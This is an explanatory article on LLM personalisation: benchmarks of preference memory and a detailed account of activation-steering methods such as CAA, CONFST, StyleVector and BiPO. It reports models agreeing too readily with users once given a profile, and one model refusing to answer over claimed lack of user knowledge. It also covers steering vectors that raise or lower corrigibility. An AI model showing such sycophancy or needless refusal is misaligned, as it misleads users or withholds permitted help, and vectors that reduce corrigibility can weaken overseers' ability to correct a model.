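Commercial products seem to be improving in the same way. OpenAI says that ChatGPT's "preference adherence" rose from 55.3 per cent in 2025 to 71.3 per cent in 2026, according to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*. On that measure, ChatGPT still fails to follow users' preferences more than a quarter of the time.

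### Preferences that nobody has put into words

If Ines never states her preference, the software has to infer it before it can include it in a prompt. This is easy when the evidence is short and in one place. When Guo and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only the conversations that revealed a preference through scattered feedback, the model was right 95 per cent of the time about whether a given answer suited the user.

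Finding the evidence in a long history is harder, and written notes can help. Guo and colleagues compared retrieval with Mem0, a system that uses a language model to extract and combine notes from conversations. The two got almost the same awareness score for direct statements, about 4.5 out of 5. For scattered feedback, Mem0 scored 4.3 and retrieval 3.7, perhaps because a note can combine evidence from several exchanges.

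Real people's preferences are harder to predict than those of synthetic people. *JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) collected daily logs from 42 people for four to six weeks, covering topics such as food, work, exercise and shopping, and added synthetic events to fill the gaps. The participants also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about preferences they had not stated in the logs, and 54 models were asked to predict their answers.

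With no information about the person, the models averaged 34.8 per cent, where guessing would give 25. With the full log they averaged 47.2 per cent, and the best reached 55.0. Adding a written profile of the person raised the average by 3.5 points. When the models were also given a deliberately vague summary of the person's survey answers, the best one, GPT-6 Astra, got only 73.2 per cent. Perfect scores may be impossible, since people might answer some of the questions differently on another day. But the gap between 55 and 73 suggests that the models missed a good deal of information that a few lines about the person could have supplied.

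Ines's pattern is simpler than most of these. It involves two topics and one property across sixty ratings, so a good model that read her whole history would probably find it. *JARVIS-Bench* suggests that a model might miss subtler tastes.

People also change their minds without saying so. Ines might mention that she has finished a cookery course but never say that she no longer needs the reason for each step. *HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation, or about 163,000 tokens. One of them likes Socratic discussion, becomes a chief executive, and then prefers direct advice. The model has to choose from five answers. When a preference has changed, one of the wrong answers usually suits the old preference.

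The best of 25 models, Claude Opus 4.5, chose correctly 52.8 per cent of the time, and ten models did worse than guessing. These scores make the models look worse than they are, because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had got wrong without seeing the history. The change of preference itself had a fairly small effect. Accuracy was 2.7 percentage points lower for changed preferences than for unchanged ones, and 29 per cent of the wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with the 25 per cent expected if errors were spread evenly.

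Li and colleagues also ran a smaller, more informative experiment with two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. For 200 questions, they cut the history to the relevant conversations, about 5,000 tokens. This should have raised the scores if forgetting were the problem, but GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 28.5 to 27.0 per cent and Gemini 4 Argon's from 63.5 to 58.0. When the researchers added one sentence in which the user stated the change, the scores rose by 22 and 11 points respectively. The models had all the evidence but often failed to infer the change from it. In a separate check on 60 items, a majority of three human readers inferred it 87 per cent of the time.

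Claude Opus 4.5's score on the changed preferences fell from 52 per cent to between 40 and 43 when it saw only retrieved or recent turns. Search methods look for text that resembles the question, and a message about a new baby does not resemble a question about risotto, even if the baby is the reason Ines now wants recipes that take ten minutes. One common search method found the conversation about the life event less often than random selection did. With Mem0, which did well with scattered feedback in RealPref, one older model scored about the same here as it did with the full history.

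*AlpsBench* (2026), which uses real conversations, also reports that models have difficulty with implicit information and with changing preferences.

A model also should not revise its profile of a user after every piece of news. Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks and found that only 17.5 per cent of the planned events in their lives, such as new experiences, clearly changed several related preferences. It may be better to ask Ines whether she still wants the reasons, because her answer would supply the one sentence that helped so much in the experiment.

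### Remembered preferences in the wrong place

Suppose the stored sentence about thorough cooking answers works perfectly, and Ines then writes that her guests arrive in twenty minutes and she needs something to serve. A thorough answer is now the wrong one, even though her general preference has not changed.

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tests this kind of judgement with 1,227 pairs of situations. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same request, but the preference should guide the answer in only one. In one pair, the user is buying coffee at a market and has a stored preference for hand-poured, single-origin coffee. The user has plenty of credit in one situation and only enough for the self-service urn in the other.

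Claude Opus 5 picked a suitable reply in both situations when it had four to choose from. When it had to write its own, it told the user with little credit to skip the urn and visit another shop later. Eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, showed a similar gap. They chose suitable replies to both situations in 24 to 66 per cent of the pairs, but wrote suitable replies to both in 4 to 18 per cent. In 71 to 92 per cent of the pairs, they applied the preference both times.

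The results for written answers may somewhat understate how well the models follow preferences, because Lu and colleagues left out any pair in which the model offered one suggestion that followed the preference and another that did not. Many users would be happy with such an answer. But the gap between choosing and writing still needs an explanation, and *Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) offers one from experiments on smaller models, most with 8 to 31 billion weights.

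The researchers first asked each model only to label stored preferences as "apply" or "suppress". On one set of tests, Gemma-4-31B correctly labelled 99 per cent of the preferences that it should suppress. When asked to write the answer instead, it failed almost completely to keep those same preferences out, with a leakage score of 9.44 out of 10.

To find out why, Jang and colleagues measured how strongly a model leaned towards applying a preference:

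s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress)

Here p is the probability that the model gives to each label, so it chooses "apply" when s is above zero. Just telling the model that it would have to write an answer afterwards raised s for both suitable and unsuitable preferences. Suppose s is 3 for a suitable preference and −1 for an unsuitable one, and both rise by 2, to 5 and 1. The model can still tell the two preferences apart as well as before, but both scores are now above zero, so it applies both preferences.

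A prompt can partly correct this by making the model label each preference before it writes. With this prompt, Qwen3.5-27B's leakage score fell from 9.51 to 3.12 on the same tests, and the model followed suitable preferences as well as before. Gemma's leakage score fell to 1.83, but Gemma followed suitable preferences less well. The smallest model, Ministral-3-8B, barely improved because it labelled nearly everything "apply" when it also had to write an answer.

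Remembered context can also make a model agree too readily. For example, Ines's profile might describe her as an experienced, self-taught cook. If she writes that rice left on the counter overnight is fine as long as she reheats it well, the assistant should correct her regardless of her experience.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 3,298 messages designed to invite agreement, and counted the answers that agreed when they should have corrected or qualified the claim. Putting a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised the rate of such answers by 6.97 percentage points on average. The rate rose for every model, from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference, so the cause was the match between the profile and the user, not just the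 extra text.

The users were synthetic and the messages provocative, so the rise could well be smaller in everyday use. But earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite, also found more agreement when models had a memory profile of the user.

The rise shrank to 2.4 points when 32,000 tokens of unrelated maths, science and coding text came between the profile and the message. Adding distance is not much of a remedy, because RealPref showed that it also weakens the effect of preferences that the user wants the model to follow. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that software could instead leave out the profile, or summarise it differently, when a question calls for factual correction.

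In 2025, Zhao and colleagues found that reminders and similar prompts had side effects. Some models invented preferences that the user had never expressed, and Claude 3 Sonnet sometimes refused to answer on the grounds that it did not know enough about the user.

### Wording and the missing dial

On average, wording seems to have little effect. In *HorizonBench*, Li and colleagues replaced the sentence stating a change in preference with a paraphrase that never named the new preference, and scores changed by at most 3.6 points. They also rewrote whole conversations so that users either stated their preferences clearly or only hinted at them. The 25 models averaged 27.9 per cent with the clear version and 26.4 with the hints. But Ines sees individual answers, and a paraphrase could improve as many of those as it spoils, leaving the average score unchanged while still looking unpredictable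 to her.

Lu and colleagues found that removing the advice to use stored preferences when relevant changed the misuse rate by at most a few percentage points in the multiple-choice test. Moving the preferences from a list into the earlier conversation also made little difference to most models, though Qwen 3.8 Max's misuse rate rose from 20 to 27 per cent.

A stricter instruction, which explained that a preference can be true without applying to the present case, had a larger effect. Claude Opus 5's misuse rate fell from 11.5 to 3.6 per cent. But seven of the eight models also became less likely to use the preference where it did fit. The instruction helped less when the models wrote their own answers. The five models with complete results still applied the preference both where it fit and where it did not in 54 to 86 per cent of pairs.

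Good prompts are also hard to carry over from one model to another. In longer conversations in PrefEval, Claude models did better when given worked examples than when told to criticise their own first draft, while the reverse was true for Llama models. A company that changes its model can keep Ines's profile, but it has to test the surrounding instructions again.

The lack of a dial matters less for preferences that have a unit, such as length. If the work answers that Ines liked averaged 90 words, her profile can ask for about 90 words, and she can change that to 80. Warmth and formality have no unit, so asking for "slightly warmer" answers leaves the model to decide how much warmer, and asking for "much warmer" may overshoot.

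Unlike prompting, steering has a numerical setting, α, which an engineer can lower from 1.0 to 0.9. But α doesn't directly measure warmth, so someone still has to test how 0.9 affects the answers.

A prompted model can have a dial too, at least for deciding whether to use a preference. Jang and colleagues estimated how much the instruction to write an answer had raised s, and subtracted that constant while the model decided. This reduced leakage and largely preserved the use of suitable preferences. But the method requires access to the model's probabilities, which Ines does not have when she types into a chat window.

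Song and colleagues' premise is therefore weakest for preferences the user has stated. A reminder or a better model fixes most of the ignoring and much of the forgetting, and a short sentence next to each question should do the same for Ines. It remains difficult to finely adjust qualities that have no unit, to infer an unstated or changed preference, and to recognise when a preference does not apply, where even the newest models often fail. Steering does not automatically avoid the last two problems, because its vector also has to come from the user's history, and a fixed vector pushes in the same direction whether Ines has all evening to cook or only twenty minutes.

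## How steering is computed from a user's past texts

The simplest way to get a steering vector from a history is to compare texts the user wanted with texts she didn't want. The system runs each text through the model, records its activation at one layer, averages each group and subtracts:

v = average h of the wanted texts − average h of the unwanted texts

The steering vector v, which researchers call the mean difference, is the model's average activation at one layer on the user's past texts minus its average on contrasting texts. Whenever the user asks a new question, the system adds αv at that layer, where α sets the strength of the steering. *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same method for emotions. Its vector for joy is the average activation for joyful texts minus the average for texts in contrasting styles.

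The subtraction is needed because an activation encodes much more than one preference. For example, the same assistant wrote all of Ines's answers, and all are in English. Both averages contain these features, so subtracting cancels them and leaves the difference between the groups. The method works to the extent that the model represents this difference as roughly the same direction in every text.

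The method can fail when a user's preferences differ by subject, as Ines's do. Suppose one number in the activation is −1 for a short answer and +1 for a long one. Ines liked 15 short work answers and 15 long cooking answers, and she disliked 15 long work answers and 15 short cooking answers. The number averages 0 for both liked and disliked answers, so the vector has no effect on length. If an engineer separates the subjects first, subtracting the disliked average from the liked average gives −1 − 1 = −2 for work and 1 − (−1) = +2 for cooking. The system then needs both vectors and a way to choose between them for each request, as FleetPilot does.

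### From one pair of words to hundreds of questions

Before 2023, researchers had used gradient descent to find each steering vector separately. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a single subtraction. Its method, activation addition, takes two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", pads them to the same number of tokens and runs both through the model. It subtracts the second prompt's activations from the first's at one layer, multiplies the difference by a strength coefficient and adds the result to the activations of the user's prompt.

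A model that normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult instead continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever" when steered with the love vector. In another test, a vector for weddings was applied to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. At the sixth layer, where the vector worked best, more than 90 per cent of the model's continuations used wedding-related words, compared with about 2 per cent without steering. The effect declined in later layers.

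A vector computed from a single pair of prompts is unreliable, because it also captures any other differences between them. *Inference-Time Intervention* (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023) instead used 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false, to help LLaMA-7B avoid common misconceptions. Each layer of the model has several components called attention heads, which bring in information from earlier tokens. The researchers trained a small classifier, or probe, on the output of each head to tell true answers from false ones. The best probe was right 83.3 per cent of the time.

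"Inference-Time Intervention" steered only the 48 attention heads with the most accurate probes, shifting each head's output in the direction from its average for false answers to its average for true ones. On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions, this raised a combined score for truthful and informative answers from 32.5 to 65.1 per cent. When the steering was too strong, the model answered "I have no comment" more often, which is truthful but uninformative.

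In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues returned to pairs of prompts but used hundreds of them. Both prompts in a pair contain the same multiple-choice question, but one ends with the letter of the answer that shows a certain behaviour and the other with the letter of the opposite answer. Since the rest of the text is identical, subtracting the activations at one letter from those at the other cancels most of what is unrelated to the behaviour. The method averages these differences and adds the result to the model's activations at every token after the user's prompt.

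In Llama 2 13B, adding the vector for corrigibility, meaning willingness to accept changes to oneself, raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83, while subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector hardly changed the probability of the sycophantic answer, which went from 0.63 to 0.60. The researchers also had to limit the strength of the vectors because large values made the text worse.

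All three methods need someone to supply the contrast, as a pair of words, a set of truth labels or an answer key. One person's texts do not include a contrasting set, so CONFST uses other users' texts.

### CONFST step by step

Song and colleagues had two objections to earlier steering methods. Averages are unreliable when the data is noisy, and most methods choose between only two directions, such as truthful and untruthful, while real users differ in many ways. CONFST therefore uses a classifier to pick out the parts of the texts that are most typical of one user. For Ines, it would work like this:

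1. Collect texts from Ines and several other users, and divide each person's texts into a training set and a held-out set. Choose one early layer of the model. From each training text, take the activations of a short stretch of tokens at a fixed place, such as the last four.
2. Train a logistic regression classifier to tell the users apart. For an activation u, it calculates a score for each user k, which is a weighted sum of the numbers in u, and turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

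   P(user k | u) = exp(wₖ·u + bₖ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ·u + bⱼ)

3. Move a window of four tokens through every held-out text, one token at a time. A text of 200 tokens gives 197 overlapping stretches. The classifier estimates the probability that each stretch belongs to Ines.
4. Keep the stretches for which this probability is above a threshold, β.
5. Average the activations of those stretches. The result is v.
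6. When Ines asks a question, add αv at chosen positions in her prompt, at the same layer, and let the model continue as usual.

The window covers four tokens, so v here consists of four lists of numbers, which the system adds to four neighbouring tokens. It affects the rest of the answer only because later tokens take in information from those four. Panickssery and colleagues instead add their vector directly to every new token.

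Step 3 covers everyone's held-out texts, so a passage somebody else wrote can contribute to Ines's vector if the classifier classifies it as typical of her. The classifier also can't distinguish users' preferences from other differences between them. If Ines is the only one who asks about cooking, the easiest way to recognise her texts is by words such as "simmer". Her vector might then make the model talk about food, regardless of how long she wants its answers to be.

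### A toy case

In CONFST, v is an average, not a difference. A model whose activations have only two numbers is enough to show what this means. Suppose the first number rises with brevity and the second with something irrelevant, such as mentions of sport. The held-out texts contain five stretches:

(2, 0), (2.2, 0.2), (1.8, −0.2), (−1, 1) and (0, 3)

The average of all five is (1, 0.8). If the classifier keeps only the first three, v is (2, 0). Now take a new prompt with the activation h = (0.5, 1) and steer it with a strength of 0.5:

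- with the average of all five: (0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (1, 0.8) = (1, 1.4)
- with CONFST: (0.5, 1) + 0.5 × (2, 0) = (1.5, 1)

The filtered vector pushes twice as far towards brevity and leaves the mentions of sport alone.

CONFST's vector keeps what all the texts have in common. Suppose every activation has a third number, which is always 5 because every text is in English. The vector becomes (2, 0, 5), and steering adds 2.5 to the third number, even though that number is the same for every user. A mean difference would cancel the 5, because the other users' average also contains it.

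A stricter threshold β removes misleading stretches, but it also leaves fewer to average, so the peculiarities of each one affect the result more. If only the stretch (2.2, 0.2) remained, the vector would equal that stretch, including its slight leaning towards sport.

### What Song and colleagues tested

These experiments simulated users by grouping texts from datasets. In the topic tests, each category of a dataset represented one user. AG News, a collection of news items, supplied four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), and a dataset of emotional messages supplied six, including anger and fear. For style, Song and colleagues grouped answers by their ratings. In HelpSteer, where answers have a verbosity rating from 0 to 4, those rated 4 represented a user who likes long answers, and those rated below 2 represented one who likes short answers.

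For the topics, they steered GPT-2 XL at its first layer. They gave it neutral openings such as "I want to know", generated 200 sentences for each direction, and had another model classify the results. One steered sentence, about a basketball team, began "I want to know the news about the Knicks". CONFST beat a baseline built from plain averages. They tried four values of β and report that, for every topic and emotion, at least one value gave a high success rate.

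This comparison somewhat favours CONFST, because it had four chances to do well on each topic. The baseline used the same strength as CONFST, although Song and colleagues say that other strengths gave it similar results. The success rate fell for sports, anger and fear as β rose. Song and colleagues say this happened because too few activations were left to represent the preference, as the toy case suggests.

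In the news test, the classifier learned from the activation of the second token of each news item, so every training example reflected only two tokens. In a separate check of how many tokens to use, the classifier was right 40 per cent of the time with four tokens and 37 per cent with one. Calling the filter's selections "confident" is therefore an overstatement, though it is encouraging that the filter helped at all with such a weak classifier.

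The style tests used Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Steering towards conciseness reduced the number of words in both models' answers to a standard set of requests, but word counts do not measure answer quality. In one printed sample, about how the US states got their names, the steered Mistral answer included the false claim that the Continental Congress had chosen the names to honour important figures. The unsteered answer also contained mistakes.

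The other style tests relied on GPT-4o mini as the judge:

- **Emotional support.** The models replied to 99 messages such as "I am feeling betrayed". Steering towards helpfulness raised the helpfulness scores, and adding the vectors for helpfulness and conciseness together produced replies that were both shorter and better rated. In some cases, steering only towards conciseness also raised the helpfulness score slightly, because the judge liked concise replies.
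- **Indirectness.** Mistral answered 94 requests to express dissatisfaction, for example to a friend who interrupts. The judge found the steered reply more indirect in 63 cases. If steering had made no difference, we would expect about 47. The vector came from ratings of humour, so it was at best a loose match for indirectness.
- **Safety.** Mistral answered 200 requests that might draw out harmful replies. The judge scored the answers from 0 to 9, with the unsteered answer fixed at 4. Both CONFST and the baseline scored above 4, and CONFST scored higher.

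Song and colleagues also combined a vector for a news topic with one for conciseness in Mistral. The output became shorter and usually stayed on topic, with slightly lower success for world and business news. This is good evidence that two vectors can work together, but not that they can when they point in opposite directions, as Ines's would.

These experiments show that CONFST can find a direction for a broad category when it has plenty of clean examples. To find the direction for conciseness, it had 463 held-out answers, which many different raters had already sorted by length. Ines has sixty exchanges in total, and the experiments did not test whether CONFST could separate her preferences from the subjects she asks about.

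It is also unclear whether an early layer is the right place to steer. Song and colleagues consider it an advantage that CONFST does not search for the best layer. They used the first or second layer throughout, and set this and the other parameters by hand. Panickssery and colleagues searched for the best layer and found that steering worked best around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and layer 14 or 15 in the 13B version.

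### Does a classifier find a better direction?

Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, compared several ways of calculating v on the same model, data and layer. They first proved a simple theorem. Suppose we have many pairs of a wanted activation h₊ and an unwanted one h₋, and we want the single vector v that brings each unwanted activation as close as possible to its partner. That means minimising the average of

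‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²

The best v is the mean difference, the average of h₊ − h₋, because the average of a set of vectors, like that of ordinary numbers, has the smallest total squared distance from all of them. However, the theorem concerns distances between activations, and a smaller distance does not necessarily mean a better answer.

Im and Li therefore tested the methods on Llama 2 7B with seven behaviours, including refusal and wealth-seeking. On multiple-choice questions, the mean difference worked better than the classifier's direction for all seven, with an average probability of the right answer 6 to 27 percentage points higher. When the model wrote its own answers, the mean difference worked better for four behaviours and the classifier's direction for three, by a wide margin for corrigibility.

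The two directions are often nearly the same. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared them using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For compassion, the similarity was 0.99 in a Llama model and 0.98 in a Qwen model. For honesty, it was 0.94 in Llama but only 0.80 in Qwen, an angle of about 37 degrees. The wanted and unwanted activations for honesty overlapped more in Qwen, so the direction that best separated them differed from the line between their averages.

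Much of the difference in Im and Li's results may therefore come from the length of the vectors. They note that the classifier's vector was much shorter than the mean difference, and they multiplied each vector by at most 3. But length does not explain everything, because when Li and colleagues tuned the strength separately for each direction in their truthfulness experiments, the mean difference still scored 42.3 per cent, compared with 34.8 for the probe's direction and 30.5 for the unsteered model.

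None of this tests CONFST directly. The classifiers in these comparisons supplied the steering direction through their weights w, whereas CONFST uses its classifier only to choose which activations to average into v. The results are a good reason to prefer averages to classifier weights, as CONFST already does. They don't show whether filtering the activations first is worth the effort, and the theorem gives some reason to think that CONFST should subtract as well as average.

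Im and Li also looked separately at the questions on which the unsteered model already favoured the right answer. On these, adding the mean difference lowered the probability of that answer for every behaviour, by between 7 and 53 points. The vector moves activations from the unwanted group to the wanted one, and it adds the same push to activations that are already in the right place. If the model would already give Ines a two-line answer about a spreadsheet, a push towards brevity could make that answer worse.

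### StyleVector: subtracting a neutral version

CONFST compares Ines with other people, so the subjects she asks about can get mixed up with the way she likes to read about them. StyleVector, described in *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), is meant to separate the two. It applies to people who write their own texts, such as a journalist who writes headlines.

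For each article x in the journalist's history, there is the headline y that she gave it. A general language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo in most of the experiments, writes another headline ŷ for the same article without seeing any of her work. The system then runs the article through the model that it wants to personalise, once with each headline, and records the activation of the last token at one layer. The style vector is the average difference over all n articles:

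v = (1/n) Σᵢ [h(xᵢ, yᵢ) − h(xᵢ, ŷᵢ)]

Both headlines are about the same article, so the subject should largely cancel, leaving what is particular to how the journalist writes. The system adds αv at every new token.

One user in the tests often wrote headlines with a colon followed by "tips for" or "what parents need to know". For an article about teenagers and the internet, the model generated "Set boundaries and rules for internet use" without steering and "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents" with it. The user's real headline was "Social Media Gone Awry: Tips for Teens to Stay Safe".

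Zhang and colleagues tested StyleVector with Llama 2 7B on six writing tasks. They measured how closely the output matched what the user had actually written, using ROUGE-L, which looks for words in the same order, and METEOR, which also counts close variants of words. The table gives the ROUGE-L scores:

| Task | Average items in a user's history | Plain model | StyleVector | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
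| Tweets | 18 | 0.251 | 0.283 | 12.8% |
| Product reviews | 34 | 0.138 | 0.145 | 5.0% |
| Reddit posts | 50 | 0.130 | 0.136 | 4.7% |
| Titles of academic papers | 90 | 0.109 | 0.137 | 25.8% |
| Abstracts | 120 | 0.206 | 0.206 | 0.2% |
| News headlines | 287 | 0.040 | 0.041 | 3.2% |

Scores improved on every task, but the gains for abstracts and headlines were too small for a reader to notice. Longer histories did not lead to larger gains. Tweets had the shortest histories and the second-largest gain, which suggests the method can help users with little data.

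StyleVector also beat retrieval and personal LoRA adapters on almost every measure. The adapters were at a disadvantage because Zhang and colleagues trained each one only on the user's own texts, without the shared first stage that OPPU uses. Preparing a style vector took 12 to 27 seconds per user, compared with 62 to 132 seconds to train an adapter. A vector takes up 0.01 MB, about 1,700 times less than an adapter, though adapters also need little storage.

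They also tried calculating the vector from the mean difference, a classifier's weights, and principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which the differences vary most. All three improved on the plain model, and the mean difference did very well despite being the simplest. Steering worked best from about layer 15 onwards, much later than the early layers CONFST uses.

It is unclear how much of a style vector is specific to the user. The user wrote one headline in each pair and GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the neutral one, so the difference between them includes anything that distinguishes human writing from that model's. Zhang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could tell users' texts from the neutral ones at every layer, and they take this as evidence that the model being steered represents personal style. But a classifier that had only learned to recognise GPT-3.5 Turbo's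 writing would also do well on this test. Liu and colleagues found that personal information moves most users' activations in a common direction, which adds to the doubt.

There is also evidence that the vectors capture particular habits, not just a general tendency to sound human. When Zhang and colleagues grouped the vectors by similarity, users in one group tended to begin headlines with a number and end them with a note in brackets, such as "(PHOTOS)". Users in another group often joined two parts of a headline with a dash.

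### Keeping only the relevant parts of a history

In StyleVector, any part of a text can influence the vector, including stock phrases that have little to do with the user. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SteerX*, tried to find the words that do reflect a preference. For each token in a past text, their method compares the probability the model gives the token when the rest of the user's history is in the context with the probability it gives without that history.

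Δ = log p(token | other history) − log p(token | no history)

If the history raises the probability of "Tips" in a headline from 2 to 8 per cent, Δ is log 4, or about 1.39. If it raises the probability of "the" from 30 to 31 per cent, Δ is only 0.03. SteerX keeps the tokens with high Δ, has a language model turn them into a readable description, and calculates the steering from that description instead of the original history. It improved both steering methods it was combined with. SteerX would still keep a word like "simmer", which is typical of Ines only because she often cooks, since her other exchanges also make it more likely.

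Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector can also mix up the style of a user's formal emails with that of their casual posts. *From Profiles to Steering Vectors* (2026) presents GLASS, a method that calculates one vector for the user's overall style and another for each cluster of similar items in their history, then applies the overall vector together with one of the cluster vectors. This might work well for Ines's ratings if the clusters happened to separate work from cooking, because each cluster would then have its own direction for length and the two would no longer cancel.

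### Vectors from feedback

Someone like Ines, who only rates answers, has no texts of her own from which to calculate a style vector. UPSHIFT, which Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues (2026), in *UPSHIFT*, tested on chat histories, instead uses the moments when a user asks the assistant to change an answer. If someone writes "make it shorter" or "show the derivation", there is an answer from before the request and another from after it. UPSHIFT subtracts the activation of the first from that of the second and averages the differences over all the user's conversations:

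v = (1/S) Σₛ (hₛ,after − hₛ,before)

S is the number of conversations. A single difference may reflect a corrected fact or a change of subject, but Wang and colleagues expect these effects to average out, leaving the user's recurring preferences. Both answers come from the same model, so the vector does not reflect the difference between human and machine writing.

Wang and colleagues tested UPSHIFT with 40 simulated users. A language model played each user from a public LinkedIn profile and discussed trending topics with one of two Qwen3 models, which had no access to the profile. For new topics, another language model was given the same profile and judged which of two answers that user would prefer. They converted the results into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. The best version of UPSHIFT raised the smaller Qwen3 model's rating from 1364 to 1605 and the larger one's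 from 1342 to 1592. A chess player with a lead of that size wins about 80 per cent of the points.

Wang and colleagues also steered the model with other users' vectors and with the user's own vector reversed. They report that the improvement depended on using the user's own vector in its original direction. StyleVector needed this kind of check, because a vector that only made answers better in general would work equally well for everyone. Still, a LinkedIn profile describes a career and does not mention how its owner likes answers written. The test shows that the vectors match what one language model predicts such a person would want, which may not be what the real person wants.

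UPSHIFT also assumes that a user mostly asks for the same kind of change. If Ines asked for shorter work answers as often as for fuller cooking answers, the changes would cancel out, just as her ratings did.

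## What "optimisation-free" and "no explicit instruction" mean

Song and colleagues' third premise is that steering needs neither optimisation nor an explicit instruction from the user. Both claims are matters of degree. Some steering methods only average activations, while others train a vector in thousands of small steps. When a user doesn't state her preference, someone else may still have to specify it.

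### What counts as optimisation

In mathematics, optimisation means finding the best value of something. Even the mean difference is a result of optimisation in this sense, because Im and Li proved that it minimises an average squared distance. But a computer can calculate it by adding, dividing and subtracting, without searching for it.

Fine-tuning takes a lot of compute because it has to search, and every step of the search needs backpropagation. It is therefore more useful to define "optimisation-free" narrowly, as not using gradients to train the language model, or to train anything else by backpropagating through the model. This definition excludes methods like LoRA, which leave the model's own weights unchanged but backpropagate through them to train a smaller set of parameters.

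Researchers use "optimisation-free" more loosely than this. Song and colleagues count prompt engineering among "optimization-free or minimal-optimization methods". In *COLD-STEER*, Sharma and Trivedi (2026) classify "prompt tuning" as not optimisation-free, but call their own method optimisation-free although it uses backpropagation.

### From averages to trained vectors

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) introduced PALRS, which does no training. The method starts with about 100 questions, each with a chosen and a rejected answer, and calculates the mean difference in activations between the chosen and rejected answers at several layers and token positions. It then picks the difference that points most strongly towards the average activation of the chosen answers, and adds a multiple of it to the model's activations.

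La Cava and Tagarelli compared PALRS with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fine-tunes a model on chosen and rejected answers without a separate reward model. For maths problems on an eight-billion-weight Llama model, PALRS took about 25 seconds and DPO took 2,444. Steering raised the share of problems the model got right from 72 to 82 per cent. The steered model also scored higher than the fine-tuned versions, even though some had trained on up to 10,000 pairs of answers.

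However, La Cava and Tagarelli chose values for the steering strength by grid search, which means trying several and keeping the best. This uses no gradients, but it is still a search and needs a score to compare the candidates. In maths, the score is the share of correct answers, but Ines would have to score the candidates herself. Everybody wants correct answers to maths problems, so the experiment is better evidence of the method's speed than of its ability to capture one person's taste.

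CONFST does slightly more training, because it fits a logistic regression classifier to tell users apart. It still meets the definition of optimisation-free, because the classifier is trained on saved activations, without backpropagation through the language model.

COLD-Steer is a borderline case. Suppose a company fine-tuned a model for a single step on answers that Ines liked. The weights would change slightly, and so would the activations for her next question. COLD-Steer estimates this change in the activations and adds it directly, without changing the weights. Sharma and Trivedi offer two ways to make the estimate. The simpler one, COLD-Kernel, uses

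v = −(1/N) Σᵢ ∂Lᵢ/∂h

where N is the number of examples and Lᵢ is the loss on example i. Each term shows how to change the activation h so that the wanted answer becomes more probable. The formula assumes that every example matters equally for the new question.

The other version, COLD-FD, first adds up the examples' loss gradients with respect to all the model's weights. It then runs the new question twice, once with the normal weights and once with weights moved by a millionth of that total, and compares the activations. Suppose one number in the activation rises from 0.5 to 0.500002. Dividing the rise by a millionth gives 2. With 50 examples and a strength of 1, COLD-FD changes that number by −2/50, or −0.04. The sign is reversed because moving the weights along the gradient increases the loss, and the aim is to reduce it.

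One advantage of COLD-FD over a fixed vector is that its shift depends on the question, so it could in principle push Ines's work answers one way and her cooking answers the other. But it has to store one gradient value for every weight, which takes as much space as a full copy of the model. A company that kept these gradients for each user would need as much storage as it would for full fine-tuning.

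With 50 example pairs, COLD-FD made a Llama 2 model choose refusal on 98 per cent of the refusal test questions, compared with 74 per cent for the mean difference. It did worse on questions about preferring short-term rewards, at 60 per cent compared with 76. The improvements were mostly smaller when the model wrote its own answers.

Sharma and Trivedi also show that the mean difference is itself a kind of gradient step. Take a pair of activations, one wanted and one unwanted, and define the loss as

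L = −½‖h₊ − h₋‖²

This loss falls as the two activations move apart. Its gradient with respect to h₊ is −(h₊ − h₋), so a step against the gradient moves h₊ by h₊ − h₋. Averaging these steps over all pairs gives the mean difference. The loss contains only activations, so calculating the step doesn't require backpropagation. COLD-Steer uses the probabilities of the answers, so it needs backpropagation once per example, but it doesn't use the resulting gradients to train anything.

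BiPO, or bi-directional preference optimisation, trains the steering vector. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models* because vectors computed from averages sometimes fail. In one of their examples, a question asks whether to keep a hoard of gold secret or report it. The researchers added the answer "(A)", for keeping it secret, and steered the model towards seeking wealth. The model still continued, "I cannot recommend that you claim the wealth without telling anyone." The activation at the letter A therefore poorly predicted what the model would write.

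BiPO starts with a vector of zeros and adjusts it to reduce this loss:

L = −log σ(β[(log p_v(y₊) − log p(y₊)) − (log p_v(y₋) − log p(y₋))])

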